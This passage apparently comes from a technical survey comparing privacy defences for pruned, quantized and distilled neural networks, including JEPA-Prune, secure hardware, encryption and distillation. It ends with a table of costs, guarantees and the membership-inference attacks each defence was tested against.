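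JEPA-Prune protects only the kind of detail used to guide the pruning. In the 1-billion-weight Llama, it cut the success rate for guessing hidden names from 12.0% to 5.3%, but the rate for organizations fell only from 33.9% to 33.6%. It also removes too few neurons to make a model much smaller, so a developer would still have to quantize it. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* warns that the removed content may resurface after quantization or further fine-tuning, as deleted text did in some unlearning experiments.

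All of these tests assume an attacker who can only query the model. Someone who has the model file could also fine-tune it or inspect the remaining neurons. For a model that ships to phones, removing personal details before training may be safer, because the weights can't contain names that the model was never trained on. An attacker could guess 5.3% of hidden names from a Gemma model fine-tuned on records cleaned this way, about the same as the 5.0% for JEPA-Prune, but the Gemma model's perplexity on new text was 62% higher than the private model's.

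### Secure hardware

Hiding part of a network inside a device's secure hardware can block attacks that need its internal values. The main obstacle is limited memory. According to Tian, Chen and colleagues, the secure area is too small for earlier designs to protect large networks from membership attacks that use gradients. A poster on the same project, *Securing Deep Neural Networks on Edge* (2024), describes splitting the computation between the secure and ordinary parts of the device, dividing up layers and quantizing the model to make it fit. Here quantization helps privacy indirectly, by making room for more of the network in the secure area.

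The last layer is an obvious candidate for protection because the white-box attacks that Fu and colleagues used rely on its gradient, and in a network like ResNet-18 it takes up little memory even at 8 bits. Black-box attacks would still work, so hiding the layer could at best remove the advantage that white-box attacks have over them.

Computing on encrypted data has the same limitation, since anyone who can read the answers can still use them to test whether a record was in the training data. It is also far slower than differential privacy (DP). Trieu and colleagues measured response times about 1,000 times as long as with DP when they used fully homomorphic encryption, which keeps data encrypted throughout the computation.

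### Distillation

Distillation can leak the teacher network's private training records even when the small student network learns entirely from public examples, because the teacher's answers carry traces of those records. Suppose a hospital's teacher network has memorized an unusual scan with an unexpected diagnosis. It may then give that diagnosis a slightly higher probability for similar public scans. A student trained on those answers picks up the same tendency, and an attacker who has the unusual scan can test the student for it.

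In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues showed that attacks on a student network can identify records from its teacher's training data, even when the teacher was never queried on those records during distillation. The attacks worked best when the student's and teacher's data were similar, which is also when distillation tends to produce a good student. The researchers concluded that distillation alone gives only limited privacy.

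Li and colleagues left distillation out of *CompLeak* because the student usually has a different architecture from the teacher, so their results do not show whether distillation leaks more or less than pruning or quantization. A formal privacy guarantee still requires training the teacher with differential privacy.

### Costs and evidence compared

| Protection | Memory and computing cost | Accuracy cost | Formal guarantee | Attacks tested |
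|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP training | Slower training that needs more memory; almost none on the device | Highest in the trial on quantized networks | Yes, if it covers every step that uses private records | Black-box and white-box membership; pair attack, only at ε of 33 or more |
| 15% dropout | Very low | Lowest in the same trial, but measured on training images | No | Black-box and white-box membership, average accuracy only |
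| Adversarial regularization | Trains an attack model as well; none on the device | Lower than DP in the same trial | No | Black-box and white-box membership, including informed attackers on pruned networks |
| Matching outputs in pairs | Some extra work in fine-tuning; none on the device | Low in most settings | No | Black-box membership, including informed attackers |
| JEPA-Prune | Trains a second model; none on the device | Low on some models, severe on some small ones | No | Black-box membership, name guessing and extraction |
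| Secure hardware | Uses scarce secure memory and slows computation | Depends on how far the network is quantized | No | Aimed at membership attacks that use gradients; does not stop attacks on outputs |
| Distillation | Trains a second network; the student is cheaper to run | Depends on the student | Only with DP training | Membership attacks on the teacher's records through the student |
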